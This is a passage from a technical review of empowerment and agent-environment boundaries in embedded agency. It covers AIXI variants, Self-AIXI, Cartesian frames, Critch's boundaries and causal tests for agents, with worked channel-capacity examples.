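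A better remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. If the agent plays similar games often enough, it gathers real data for every row. It must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary choices. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

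Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, but taking the same action regularly can have different effects. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies to be a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. A rare, random theft may go unpunished, or the interviewer may not foresee it, but an applicant that steals regularly won't get the job.

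This is a serious problem for capacity, because the maximum is over how often the agent uses each action. Suppose the guard can either keep watch or steal, and the interviewer tolerates at most a 1% chance of theft. A table built from exploration contains two actions with two distinguishable results, which gives a capacity of 1 bit. To send that bit, the guard would have to steal half the time, and the interviewer would never hire a guard with that policy. The most influence the guard can have and still get the job is H(0.01), or 0.08 bits. Shannon's formula assumes that the table stays the same when the sender changes the action probabilities, but this is false if something in the environment can read those probabilities and react to them.

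These difficulties don't arise for an outside observer, who can see that the agent should take the ten by imagining a different agent in its place. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this requires already having divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work". Klyubin and colleagues left such a hole when they removed the controller, but the agent itself would have to make the division from inside.

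### Actions as events that an agent claims as its own

*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) models a subject's experience as a series of events, with nothing marking any of them as actions in advance. The subject tags an event as its own by treating it as an intervention, and treats everything else as an observation. The subject updates its beliefs differently in each case.

Ortega's example is a visitor from space who finds a barometer. The visitor doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the reverse, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. In this example, unlike on Earth, a low reading goes with sun three times out of four, and a high reading goes with rain three times out of four. If the visitor sees a low reading and then rain, the probabilities stay at 1/2, because both hypotheses give that combination the same probability.

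If the visitor sets the barometer to low by hand and then sees rain, the probability that the weather controls the barometer rises to 2/3. Rain had a probability of 1/2 if the weather controls the barometer and only 1/4 if the barometer controls the weather, and (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Ortega doesn't calculate empowerment, but these numbers can be used to estimate it with and without the tag. If the visitor treats setting the barometer as one more observation, the chance of sun is 3/4 after "low" and 1/4 after "high", which gives a capacity of 0.19 bits, as though the visitor could influence the weather. If the visitor treats it as an intervention, the chances are 5/8 and 3/8, and the capacity is 0.05 bits. It isn't zero because the visitor still considers it possible that the barometer controls the weather. After the experiment with rain, the capacity falls to 0.02 bits.

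An intervention in this sense also avoids the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem, because its effects depend on the mechanisms that remain in place and not on how probable the action was beforehand. But the model must contain those mechanisms, with the action as a separate variable. Demski and Garrabrant add that their agents sometimes have to suppose something that is logically impossible given their own source code, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover this.

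Ortega leaves open how a subject decides which events to tag and whether it has to learn the criterion. Tagging an event also destroys the evidence for the tag. Before the intervention, the visitor gave "low" and "high" equal chances. Immediately afterwards, "low" has probability 1, as if it had been the visitor's choice all along, and the earlier probabilities can't be recovered. According to Ortega, a subject that had to learn which events are its actions could unambiguously classify an event as an action only if it had no other explanation for that event. An embedded agent that knows some neuroscience, or has read its own code, always has another explanation.

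### A policy that nothing can overwrite

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, avoids these questions by treating actions and percepts as different kinds of thing. A percept is an observation together with a reward. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight, favoring simpler ones, and adjusts the weights according to its percepts. It then plans by assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

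Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI's assumption that its policy is fixed. AIXI's actions can depend on what it perceives, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real computer's program is stored as charges in a chip, so events in the environment can overwrite it.

Suppose a robot controls a lamp by wire and is about to pass a strong magnet that would erase its program, leaving it to send the signal "down" forever. Like AIXI, the robot's planner assumes that it will always choose its own signals. It can account for a cut wire, because the wire is part of the environment. But the magnet would leave the wire intact and the lamp would still follow the signal, so the planner calculates that it will have 1 bit of control over the lamp after passing the magnet, when it will actually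 have none because its program will have been erased.

AIXI could in principle consider the hypothesis that the lamp stops responding to its signals after the magnet. But this rule is more complicated than "the lamp follows the signal", and AIXI can't collect evidence for it because AIXI no longer exists after the magnet.

If a fault only sometimes replaces the program's signal, the program keeps some control, but less than the planner calculates.

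An outside observer who followed the 2005 procedure would also report 1 bit for the erased robot, because that procedure discards the controller and tests the body. This value correctly measures what the body allows, but it is wrong for a robot deciding whether to go near the magnet. The rule that a dead agent has zero empowerment would give the right value, but the modeler has to add it by hand.

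### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, which they call Joint AIXI. It treats the history as one sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and predicts all of it with the universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all the distributions that a computer can approximate from below. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and predicts the percept that follows. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Wyeth writes that people generally assumed AIXI would fail as an embedded agent, but that no solid formal proof had turned up.

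Wyeth and Hutter use an environment with two actions, in which each percept is a copy of the action just taken. This is the working switch, with a capacity of 1 bit. Using an earlier theorem about sequence prediction, they show that for some sequences of actions, however long the history, there are later steps at which Joint AIXI's model gives the copy a probability clearly below 1. The total probability that the model gives to the percepts, given the actions, goes to 0, while for AIXI's ordinary mixture it always stays above some fixed positive number.

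They also find a partial fix. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs behind it stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the model eventually learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

Together, the two results show that the model assigns the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong percept, since after rescaling the copy gets a probability close to 1 on the same sequences. Suppose the model gives the copy 90% and an ending 10% after either action. If we count an ending as a third outcome, the capacity is 0.9 bits, compared with 0.53 bits if the 10% went to the wrong percept instead. An agent with this model would still underestimate its control over the switch, but by less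 than in the second case.

The failure also depends on a worst-case sequence of actions. No computer program can generate the sequences in the proof, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce one. So they have shown that the model can fail to learn a working switch, but not that this happens when Joint AIXI chooses the actions.

Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence, giving more weight to hypotheses that made its latest action probable. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would learn from having taken it, rather than by the action's effects, as in causal decision theory.

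### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed joint prediction into a general theory. Their embedded Bayesian agents use hypotheses called universes, each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. A weighted mixture of universes contains a self-model, which predicts the next action from the history, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept from the history and the action. The agent updates its weights twice per step, first on its action and then on the percept.

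As a result, an action can affect a prediction in two ways. It may cause the percept within each universe, and it also shifts belief towards universes in which the agent takes that action. The second effect can help the agent choose actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can conclude that if it cooperates, so will the copy. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly for this reason, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

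Treating an agent's own actions as evidence about its environment is a disadvantage when measuring control. Suppose a manufacturer sends robots that press "up" 90% of the time to buildings where the lamp is always on, and robots that press "down" 90% of the time to buildings where it is always off. None of the switches is connected. A new robot that initially considers both types of building equally likely and then presses "up" becomes 90% confident that the lamp in its building is on. Under its environment model, the lamp therefore has a 90% chance of being on after "up" and a 10% chance after "down". With these figures, the capacity formula gives 0.53 bits of control over a lamp that the robot can't affect.

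If the robot's press is treated as an intervention, it doesn't change the weights, so the chance is 50% in both rows and the capacity is 0. The evidential figure also drops to 0 as soon as the robot sees the lamp, because it then knows which building it is in. In the game against a copy, the agent can't learn from experience that the link is a coincidence, because the copy really does move in step with it. The evidential table gives 1 bit of influence over the copy, and the causal table gives none. Meulemans and colleagues don't apply their model to empowerment, so this comparison is an inference. It suggests that an agent might reasonably use one table to choose its actions and the other to measure its control.

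The theory also runs into undefined probabilities, like the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem. The agent searches all possible policies for the best one, including policies that take actions the self-model rules out, and the environment model is undefined after such actions. The theory therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the mixture gives every possible history a probability above 0. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

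Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth if the mixture has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some weight to the real universe. This condition is hard to satisfy because the real universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on the mixture. They satisfy it with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and with a construction of their own.

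Neither condition guarantees a correct row for an action the agent never takes. Suppose an agent likes light and always presses "up", although its switch works in both positions. Its mixture contains the real universe, where it always presses "up", and the random universe. The prediction after "up" becomes nearly perfect. But only the random universe allows "down", so the prediction after "down" stays at 50% on and 50% off however long the agent waits. That table has a capacity of 0.32 bits, while the real switch has a capacity of 1 bit. The convergence theorem still holds because it covers only the histories that occur.

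The laws of a universe also cover the agent's later actions, so a universe can contain a magnet that overwrites the agent. Whether the agent takes this into account depends on how it plans. The version that plans all the way ahead ignores the self-model and assumes that every future action is free, as AIXI does. Another version chooses only its next action freely and uses the self-model to predict the rest, so it could foresee that the erased robot would send only "down". Meulemans and colleagues use this second version to estimate reward, but one could measure control the same way, by maximising over the next action and using the self-model to predict the later ones. This would resemble setting the motor of the three-bit world once and then letting the laws determine what follows.

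### Self-AIXI

The idea of planning a single step ahead comes from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over environments and a separate mixture ζ over the policies it might be following. At each step, given the history h, it takes the action a with the highest value Q(h,a), assuming it will then act as ζ predicts. It then updates ζ on that action, so it comes to predict its own improvements. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

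*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI also describes human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will follow. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI is still a dualistic agent. Its actions change its beliefs about itself but not about the world. The manufacturer's robots would therefore not mislead it, but it would also see no connection between its choice and its copy's.

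The problem of actions not taken comes back in the proof that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues have to assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it would not fall much further short of the best possible result after an unusual action than after its usual ones. They conjecture that this holds apart from some exotic cases. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, credit Wyeth with pointing out that assumptions in the proof are unjustified. They replace these assumptions with forced exploration, so their version of Self-AIXI picks an action at random with a small probability τ. They prove that it eventually comes within a small margin, which depends on τ, of the best possible performance, as long as its mixtures contain the real environment and its own policy.

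The proof also indicates how much experience an agent would need to fill in its table. Kim and Lee bound the error in the agent's estimates for plans it doesn't normally follow, and the bound grows by a factor of |A|/τ for each step of the plan, where |A| is the number of actions. With the five actions of the 2005 grid and 10% exploration (τ = 0.1), the factor is 50 for one step and 50⁵, or about 310 million, for five. An agent could learn one-step empowerment this way fairly soon, but for five steps it would need either extremely accurate predictions or some knowledge of how the grid works. Exploration can also kill the agent before it completes its table. Catt and colleagues mention that agents with some stronger guarantees of optimality are certain to die.

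### Is a term in Self-AIXI empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim a direct connection between Self-AIXI and empowerment. They add a term to the agent's rule, so that it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(h,a) − λ log [π\*(a|h) / ζ(a|h)].

Here π\* is the optimal policy and λ sets the weight of the new term. They describe the term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the definition that Catt and colleagues give contains only Q, which is the case λ = 0. Averaged over the optimal policy's actions, the logarithm becomes

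D(π\*‖ζ) = Σ π\*(a|h) log [π\*(a|h) / ζ(a|h)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly ζ predicts π\*. It is 0 if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. For k steps, Hayashi and Takahashi then write

variational empowerment = max over q of the expected value of [−Σ D(π\*ᵢ‖ζᵢ)] + I(actions; outcome).

As Self-AIXI learns, D goes to 0, so they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

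Variational empowerment is an established method for estimating mutual information that is too hard to calculate directly. It trains a model, q, to infer actions from their outcome. The average of log [q(actions|outcome) / p(actions)] is never more than the true mutual information. The difference is a divergence between q and the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome, so it is zero when q matches those probabilities.

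Hayashi and Takahashi replaced both of these with policies. But a policy predicts an action from what happened before it, whereas the guesser infers it from what happened afterwards, so only the guesser's success depends on whether the action had an effect. For example, a person who always flips a switch up is easy to predict, whether or not the switch is connected to anything.

We can check this with a lamp and an agent whose optimal policy is always to press "up", because it is rewarded either for light or for the position of the switch.

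| Switch | What ζ predicts | −D(π\*‖ζ) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | "Up" half the time | −1 bit | 1 bit |
| Working | Always "up" | 0 | 1 bit |
| Disconnected | "Up" half the time | −1 bit | 0 |
| Disconnected | Always "up" | 0 | 0 |

The term changes with the agent's knowledge of itself but is the same for both switches, while capacity depends on the switch and not on ζ's predictions. The term contains no outcome and is at most 0, whereas capacity is at least 0. The formula maximizes over q, the agent's model of itself, rather than over the probabilities of its actions, so the term measures how well the agent predicts the optimal policy rather than a capacity over actions.

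Any empowerment in the formula must come from the other term, I(actions; outcome). Hayashi and Takahashi first define this term as a maximum over action probabilities, so it equals the ordinary channel capacity and does not increase when ζ improves. Later they tie those probabilities to the optimal policy. If that policy always presses "up", the mutual information is 0 because the action never varies.

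The rule also has a sign problem. Suppose both actions have the same value Q, the optimal policy chooses "up" 90% of the time, and ζ predicts "up" only half the time. With λ above 0, the rule subtracts points from "up" and adds them to "down", which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The paper's appendix first sets λ above 0 and later below 0. A negative λ would correct the rule but reverse the penalty in the objective that the paper derives from the rule.

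Hayashi and Takahashi also conclude that universal agents seek power for its own sake, not only as a means to reward. They imagine a choice between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where the agent has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent with a bonus for capacity would prefer the region with many actions. But once an agent can predict itself in both regions, the term Hayashi and Takahashi identify is 0 in both, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

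## Where to draw the line between agent and environment, 2020 to 2025

Every empowerment value so far depended on first choosing which variables belong to the agent. In the three-bit world, moving the boundary outwards raised the agent's influence from 1 bit to 3. Between 2020 and 2025, several researchers studied this choice directly, and they disagree about whether experiments can settle it.

### Cartesian frames

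Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, treats the boundary as a way of describing the world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of acts, a set E of environment states, and a function that assigns a possible world a · e to each act a and environment state e. We can write a frame as a table, with a row for each act and a column for each environment state. The same set of possible worlds allows many different frames, each with its own agent.

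In one example, a driver can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road is slow in rain and has a good view only in sun, while the highway is always fast. The worlds in this frame are numbers that measure how much the driver likes the result. Later she discovers a country road that is fast and pretty in any weather.

Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate empowerment, but a frame contains the information needed to calculate it. Once we fix the weather, each road leads to exactly one result, so the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different results in that weather's column.

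| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Empowerment without the country road | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Empowerment with all three roads | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |

The 0 for cloudy weather comes from the choice of worlds. The driver can still end up on either road, but she likes both results equally, and this frame records only how much she likes the result. If the worlds also recorded the route, the figure would be 1 bit. A coarser set of worlds can merge results but not split them, so it can never raise the capacity.

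These figures assume that the driver knows the weather. If she doesn't, we need probabilities for the columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues leave to future work. If all three kinds of weather are equally likely, a driver with two roads has a capacity of 0.47 bits when she doesn't know the weather and an average of 0.67 bits when she does.

Two acts with identical rows count as one act in the theory. If a map lists the highway twice, once for each lane, merging the two entries doesn't affect capacity, as with the 99 equivalent actions in Jung and colleagues' example. This holds even if the results are noisy, because both terms of H(Y) − H(Y|X) depend only on the entries' combined probability. Duplicating a column, however, can change the average unless the column's original probability is split between the copies. If we add a drizzle column identical to the one for rain and still weight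 all columns equally, the two-road average rises from 0.67 to 0.75 bits, although the roads are the same.

Garrabrant (2020) defined a notion of control specific to frames in a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*. Let S be any set of worlds.

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can do both.

The theory of Cartesian frames describes an agent by the facts it controls instead of its outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the theory therefore depends less on whether we count an agent's mouth movements or its words as its output.

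The driver with two roads controls nothing in this sense. Both roads give a 5 under cloud, so no set can contain every result of one road and none of the other's. Yet she has 1 bit of empowerment in rain and in sun. If she can also take the country road, she controls whether the result is a 6.

This kind of control has to hold in every column at once, while empowerment can be high in one column and 0 in another. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, but in one column a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row has the same entry in that column, so the agent controls nothing, even though its empowerment is 1 bit in rain and 1 bit in sun. Its empowerment in the meteor column is 0, which agrees with Klyubin and colleagues' rule for dead agents. Here the 0 follows from the identical entries, but someone still had to choose those entries.

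Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of acts. An agent can observe whether the world is in S if, for any two of its acts, it has an act that copies one of them when the world is in S and the other when it isn't. In any frame with at least one environment state, an agent can't both observe and control the same S. This resembles the ceiling on the sum of plasticity and empowerment, but observation and plasticity differ for a bystander with only one act. The bystander trivially meets the definition of observing every S, while its plasticity is 0 because its action never varies.

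### Subagents and transposition

A driver who decides never to take the country road has fewer rows and the same columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call her an additive subagent of the driver who can choose among all three roads. A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent. The team's acts are combinations of its members' acts, and each member's environment includes the other members' choices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent.

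In a frame without noise, a subagent never has more bits in a column than the larger agent has in the matching column, because the larger agent can reach all the same results. But the subagents' bits don't always add up to the larger agent's. Suppose two people each control a switch for a lamp that lights only when the switches are in different positions. Each person has 1 bit whatever the other does, and the pair also has only 1 bit.

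The two robots with identical code do not contradict this, even though drawing the boundary around both lowered the capacity from 1 bit to 0. A team of two robots has four combinations of switch positions, and an agent whose switches always match has only two of them. The matching agent is therefore a subagent of the team, and neither robot is a subagent of the matching agent.

Exchanging rows and columns turns the environment into the agent. In the driver's table, the weather then has three acts, with 1.58 bits of empowerment over a driver on the seaside road and none over a driver on either of the other two roads. Like the mirror of plasticity and empowerment, the table doesn't mark one side as the agent. The theory also takes the agent's free choice among its acts as given. It lets us calculate exactly once someone has drawn a boundary, but gives no reason to draw it in one place rather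 than another.

### Leaks in a boundary

Another way to find the boundary is to examine how information flows. Rosas, Mediano, Biehl, Polani and colleagues (2020) note that one of the broadest accounts of perception-action loops uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates an inside from an outside, so once the values of those variables are known, the inside gives no further information about the outside.

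Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, adapted this idea to define living systems. Examples of boundaries include cell membranes, fences and national borders. The definition divides the state of the world at each step into the interior, or viscera (V), the active boundary (A), the passive boundary (P), and the environment (E). The interior mainly controls A, which we can read as the system's actions, and the environment mainly controls P, which we can read as its perceptions.

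No real boundary is perfect, so Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

exfiltration = I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state, including its perceptions, already provides. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Each can be summarized by its average over time or by its largest value.

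For example, suppose someone outside a robot tosses a fair coin every minute, and the robot's sensor shows the result a minute later. The robot's memory normally copies the sensor, but one time in ten, a stray magnetic field writes the newest toss directly into the memory. The infiltration is H(0.05) − ½H(0.1), or about 0.05 bits per minute. If the field did this every time, the infiltration would be 1 bit per minute, and the sensor would no longer affect the memory. AIXI's assumption that nothing can overwrite its policy is close to an assumption of zero infiltration.

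In Critch's split, the action channel has A as its input and later values of P as its output. Exfiltration is influence that bypasses this channel. If the robot's processor heats up under heavy load and the robot's thermometer registers the heat, the robot affects its sensor without using A, so the capacity from A does not include that influence.

Like all measures of observed information, these measures cannot detect the influence of something that never varies. If the coin always came up heads, E would never vary, so the infiltration would be 0 even with the magnetic field on. In a deterministic world with only one possible starting state, every split of the variables has zero leakage, including one that puts half the robot in the environment. To trust a low value, we would have to know what happens when somebody changes the environment from outside.

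Low leakage also doesn't single out one boundary. A boundary around the whole world has no infiltration because nothing is outside it, and a cell, a person and a country may all have fairly low leakage at once. Critch also requires the boundary and the interior together to carry out a decision process that keeps the whole arrangement going. This condition rules out many arbitrary regions but deliberately allows nested systems, so the person and the cell can both qualify.

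Critch also considers functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs. Such an agent in effect draws its boundary around all of its copies, as the two robots would if they thought of themselves as one. Critch says this moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, where someone still has to decide what counts as an input or an output, and when two functions count as the same.

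### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and proposes using interventions to test for this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but it can slip the wrong way on the ice, so its position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

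Kenton and colleagues give each of these variables a second one, a mechanism variable, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is the slip probability, and the mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The test then goes as follows:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. If p falls to 0.25, trying to go right gets the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that has learned about the new ice tries to go left.
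2. Cut the choice off from everything it affects and repeat the change. The mouse no longer responds, so it was responding for the sake of the consequences. This marks D as a decision.
3. Restore the choice's effects, but cut off the effects of the variable whose mechanism changed. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops caring about the ice. It still responds to changes in where the cheese is, so the cheese is its goal and its position is only a means.

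The mouse has to find out about each change, for example by playing many rounds under the new conditions. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and which of them belong together. Among other things, the agents must choose optimally, and experimenters must be able to replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. They also give cases in which the procedure fails. For instance, it treats a human and a robot that share the same goal as a single agent.

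The capacity from the mouse's choice D to its position X is 1 − H(0.25), or about 0.19 bits. A clockwork toy that always tries to go right and slips as often as the mouse has the same capacity, because the capacity depends only on what would happen to X if somebody set D by hand. The toy isn't an agent by this test, because it never adapts when the ice or the cheese changes. Empowerment can't be calculated until a decision variable has been chosen, so it can't be used to identify one.

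We also can't find the decision by looking for the variable with the most influence. The capacity from the mouse's position to the cheese is 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, while the capacity from its choice to the cheese is 1 − H(0.3), or 0.12 bits. If we looked for the highest capacity, we would pick the position, which the mouse doesn't choose directly.

The adaptation test handles a case that realised influence gets wrong. A mouse that always goes right has a realised influence of 0, just like the toy, but would do something else if the ice changed.

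Whether a thermostat counts as part of an agent depends on whether we include the process that designed it. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the new heater. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not a trained policy that no longer learns.

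Where the line is drawn also changes what counts as an action. For example, a robot might receive either of two observations and have four possible responses to each. The trained robot's output at any moment is one of four responses, so it carries at most 2 bits. The training process selects a whole policy from 4² = 16 deterministic policies, so its choice can convey up to 4 bits to an observer who sees the responses to both observations.

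The test works well if the parts of a system have separate mechanisms. An experimenter can make the ice slipperier without altering the mouse's brain. In a closed world where one rule governs everything, such as the Game of Life, changing how the surroundings respond to a glider means changing the rule that the glider's own cells also follow. The experiment would need a rule that treats the glider's cells differently from the rest, and writing that rule requires knowing which cells belong to the glider.

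### The boundary and the best policy

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) showed that moving the boundary can change which behaviour is best. In a typical setup, software shrinks a video game's image before a learning program receives it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or the agent. The program behaves the same either way, but the theoretically optimal value of each move can differ.

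The optimal policy can also change, as in this variant of Jiang's example. A robot walks down one of two corridors and presses a green or a red button at the end. Only one button gives a reward, and it is the green one 90% of the time in the left corridor and 60% in the right. A label shows which button gives the reward, but the robot's camera software discards it.

If the camera software belongs to the agent, the agent receives the label, and a perfect agent gets the reward every time in either corridor, so it has no reason to prefer the left one. If the software belongs to the environment, the agent never receives the label, and its best policy is to go left and press green.

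Empowerment over the reward changes with the boundary too:

| The camera software belongs to | Left corridor | Right corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The environment | 0.53 bits | 0.03 bits |

An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore be indifferent between the corridors under one boundary and always go left under the other.

Where we draw the boundary matters when we ask what the best policy would be. It matters for empowerment for the same reason, since both involve a maximum over things the agent could do. As Jiang points out, the boundary doesn't affect the average reward of a fixed policy from a given starting distribution, because anyone can run the policy and count the rewards.

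Jiang also describes an extreme boundary where the environment's starting state already contains the outcome of every later random event. In the mouse example, this state determines whether the mouse slips. Given that state, the mouse's position either matches its choice or is the opposite, so the capacity is 1 bit instead of 0.19. That figure would be right for a mouse that knew when it would slip. Using the columns of a Cartesian frame to represent random events has the same effect.

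### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the plasticity paper, extends the dependence on choices to agency in general. It argues that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of commitments made beforehand. It starts from four conditions for agency that are common in biology and philosophy, and finds that each depends on a commitment.

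| To be an agent, a system must | Somebody first has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Be separate from its surroundings | Where the boundary is | A stick may or may not count as part of the person using it |
| Be the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | A wrecking ball knocks over a wall |
| Have goals | What counts as a meaningful goal | A broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees |
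| Adapt its behaviour to its goals | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs |

The paper is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. They also cite the wrong result from Jiang for the claim that optimal policies depend on the boundary. They cite Proposition 10, which is about whether data can confirm an assumption that learning theorists often make. The claim is correct, and there is support for it elsewhere in Jiang's paper.

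Their case is strongest for the choice of variables, because Kenton and colleagues accept it. If a model leaves out a decision, Kenton and colleagues' procedure instead labels the variables that depend directly on it as decisions. For example, if the model omits the mouse's choice, the mouse's position becomes the decision. They also analyse a learning system made of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, and a model with fewer variables contains only one, but they regard both models as accurate. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the line between the variables a model explains and those it leaves unexplained as specific to each agent.

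The argument is weaker for goals. Someone who only watches can interpret any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that interventions leave fewer interpretations open. If experimenters changed the heater or the room, the broken thermostat would behave as before, which is evidence that 20 degrees is not its goal in the way that cheese is the mouse's goal.

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the claim that agency depends on the frame. Kenton and colleagues require that researchers can measure and change each variable, that its values cover every possibility without overlapping, and that no variable's value logically rules out a value of another. Within those limits, two laboratories that use the same variables and run the same experiments should find the same agent. Researchers still choose the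 variables, but experiments can check the consequences of each choice.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose we want to know whether a mouse on ice has less control over getting the cheese than a mouse on a dry floor, where it never slips. The mouse on ice has 0.12 bits of control and the other has 0.53 if we measure from their choices, but both have 0.53 if we measure from their positions. If one researcher measured the mouse on ice from its position and another measured the mouse on the dry floor from its choice, they would wrongly conclude that the ice makes no difference.

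If experiments can identify the decision, we should measure both mice's control from their choices, and the comparison has a definite answer. We can still compare the mice if agency depends on the frame, but we have to state which variables we used. The mouse on the dry floor has at least as much control as the other in both frames.

Some rules also hold between frames. If a choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position, the capacity from the choice can't exceed the capacity from the position. These rules usually give only an upper or lower limit on empowerment. Converting it exactly from one frame to another requires the full table for every link in the chain.

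Which system has more control can depend on where the boundary is drawn. For example, the robot in the left corridor has camera software that discards the label, while another robot is in a corridor that has no label but where green works 95% of the time. The second robot has 0.71 bits of empowerment under either boundary. The first has 1 bit if its camera software is part of the agent and 0.53 bits if it isn't.

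The test that Kenton and colleagues propose could help here. We could change the rewards so that reading the label matters more, and see whether the camera software starts to pass the label on. If it does, the software responds to the consequences of what it discards and belongs with the agent, whereas fixed software belongs with the environment. But if the robot's engineers would notice the lost rewards and rewrite the software, the answer depends on whether we count the engineers as part of the system, as it did with the thermostat and its designers.

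## Physical interfaces, energy costs and language-model agents, 2025 to 2026

Most models of empowerment put everything between an action and a later sensor reading into one table of probabilities. A switch that fails 10% of the time gives the same table whether the cause is a trembling finger, a loose wire or a bad light detector. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 model the factors behind these probabilities, namely environmental conditions, the energy that actions use, and the other agents that affect the result.

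### Settings and conditions

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, calls sensors and actuators bridges and divides each of them in two. The agent owns the settings, such as where a camera points or how a hand grips. The world owns the conditions, such as whether something blocks the camera's view or how slippery the object is. The intended action A, the agent's settings κˢ and the world's conditions κˣ together determine the control U that actually reaches the world:

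U = α(A, κˢ, κˣ).

U and the present state determine the next state. The agent's next observation depends on that state and on both halves of the sensor.

Suppose a lamp's circuit has a breaker, and the switch works only when the breaker is on. For a person who doesn't know the breaker's position and thinks both equally likely, "up" lights the lamp half the time and "down" never does, so the switch has a capacity of 0.32 bits. If the person can see the breaker, the average capacity rises to 0.5 bits. If they can also reach it, they can turn it on first and have the full 1 bit. A single table of probabilities for the switch and lamp would show only the 0.32 bits, not how to increase it. Csaky uses the term "interface empowerment" for control over conditions such as the breaker.

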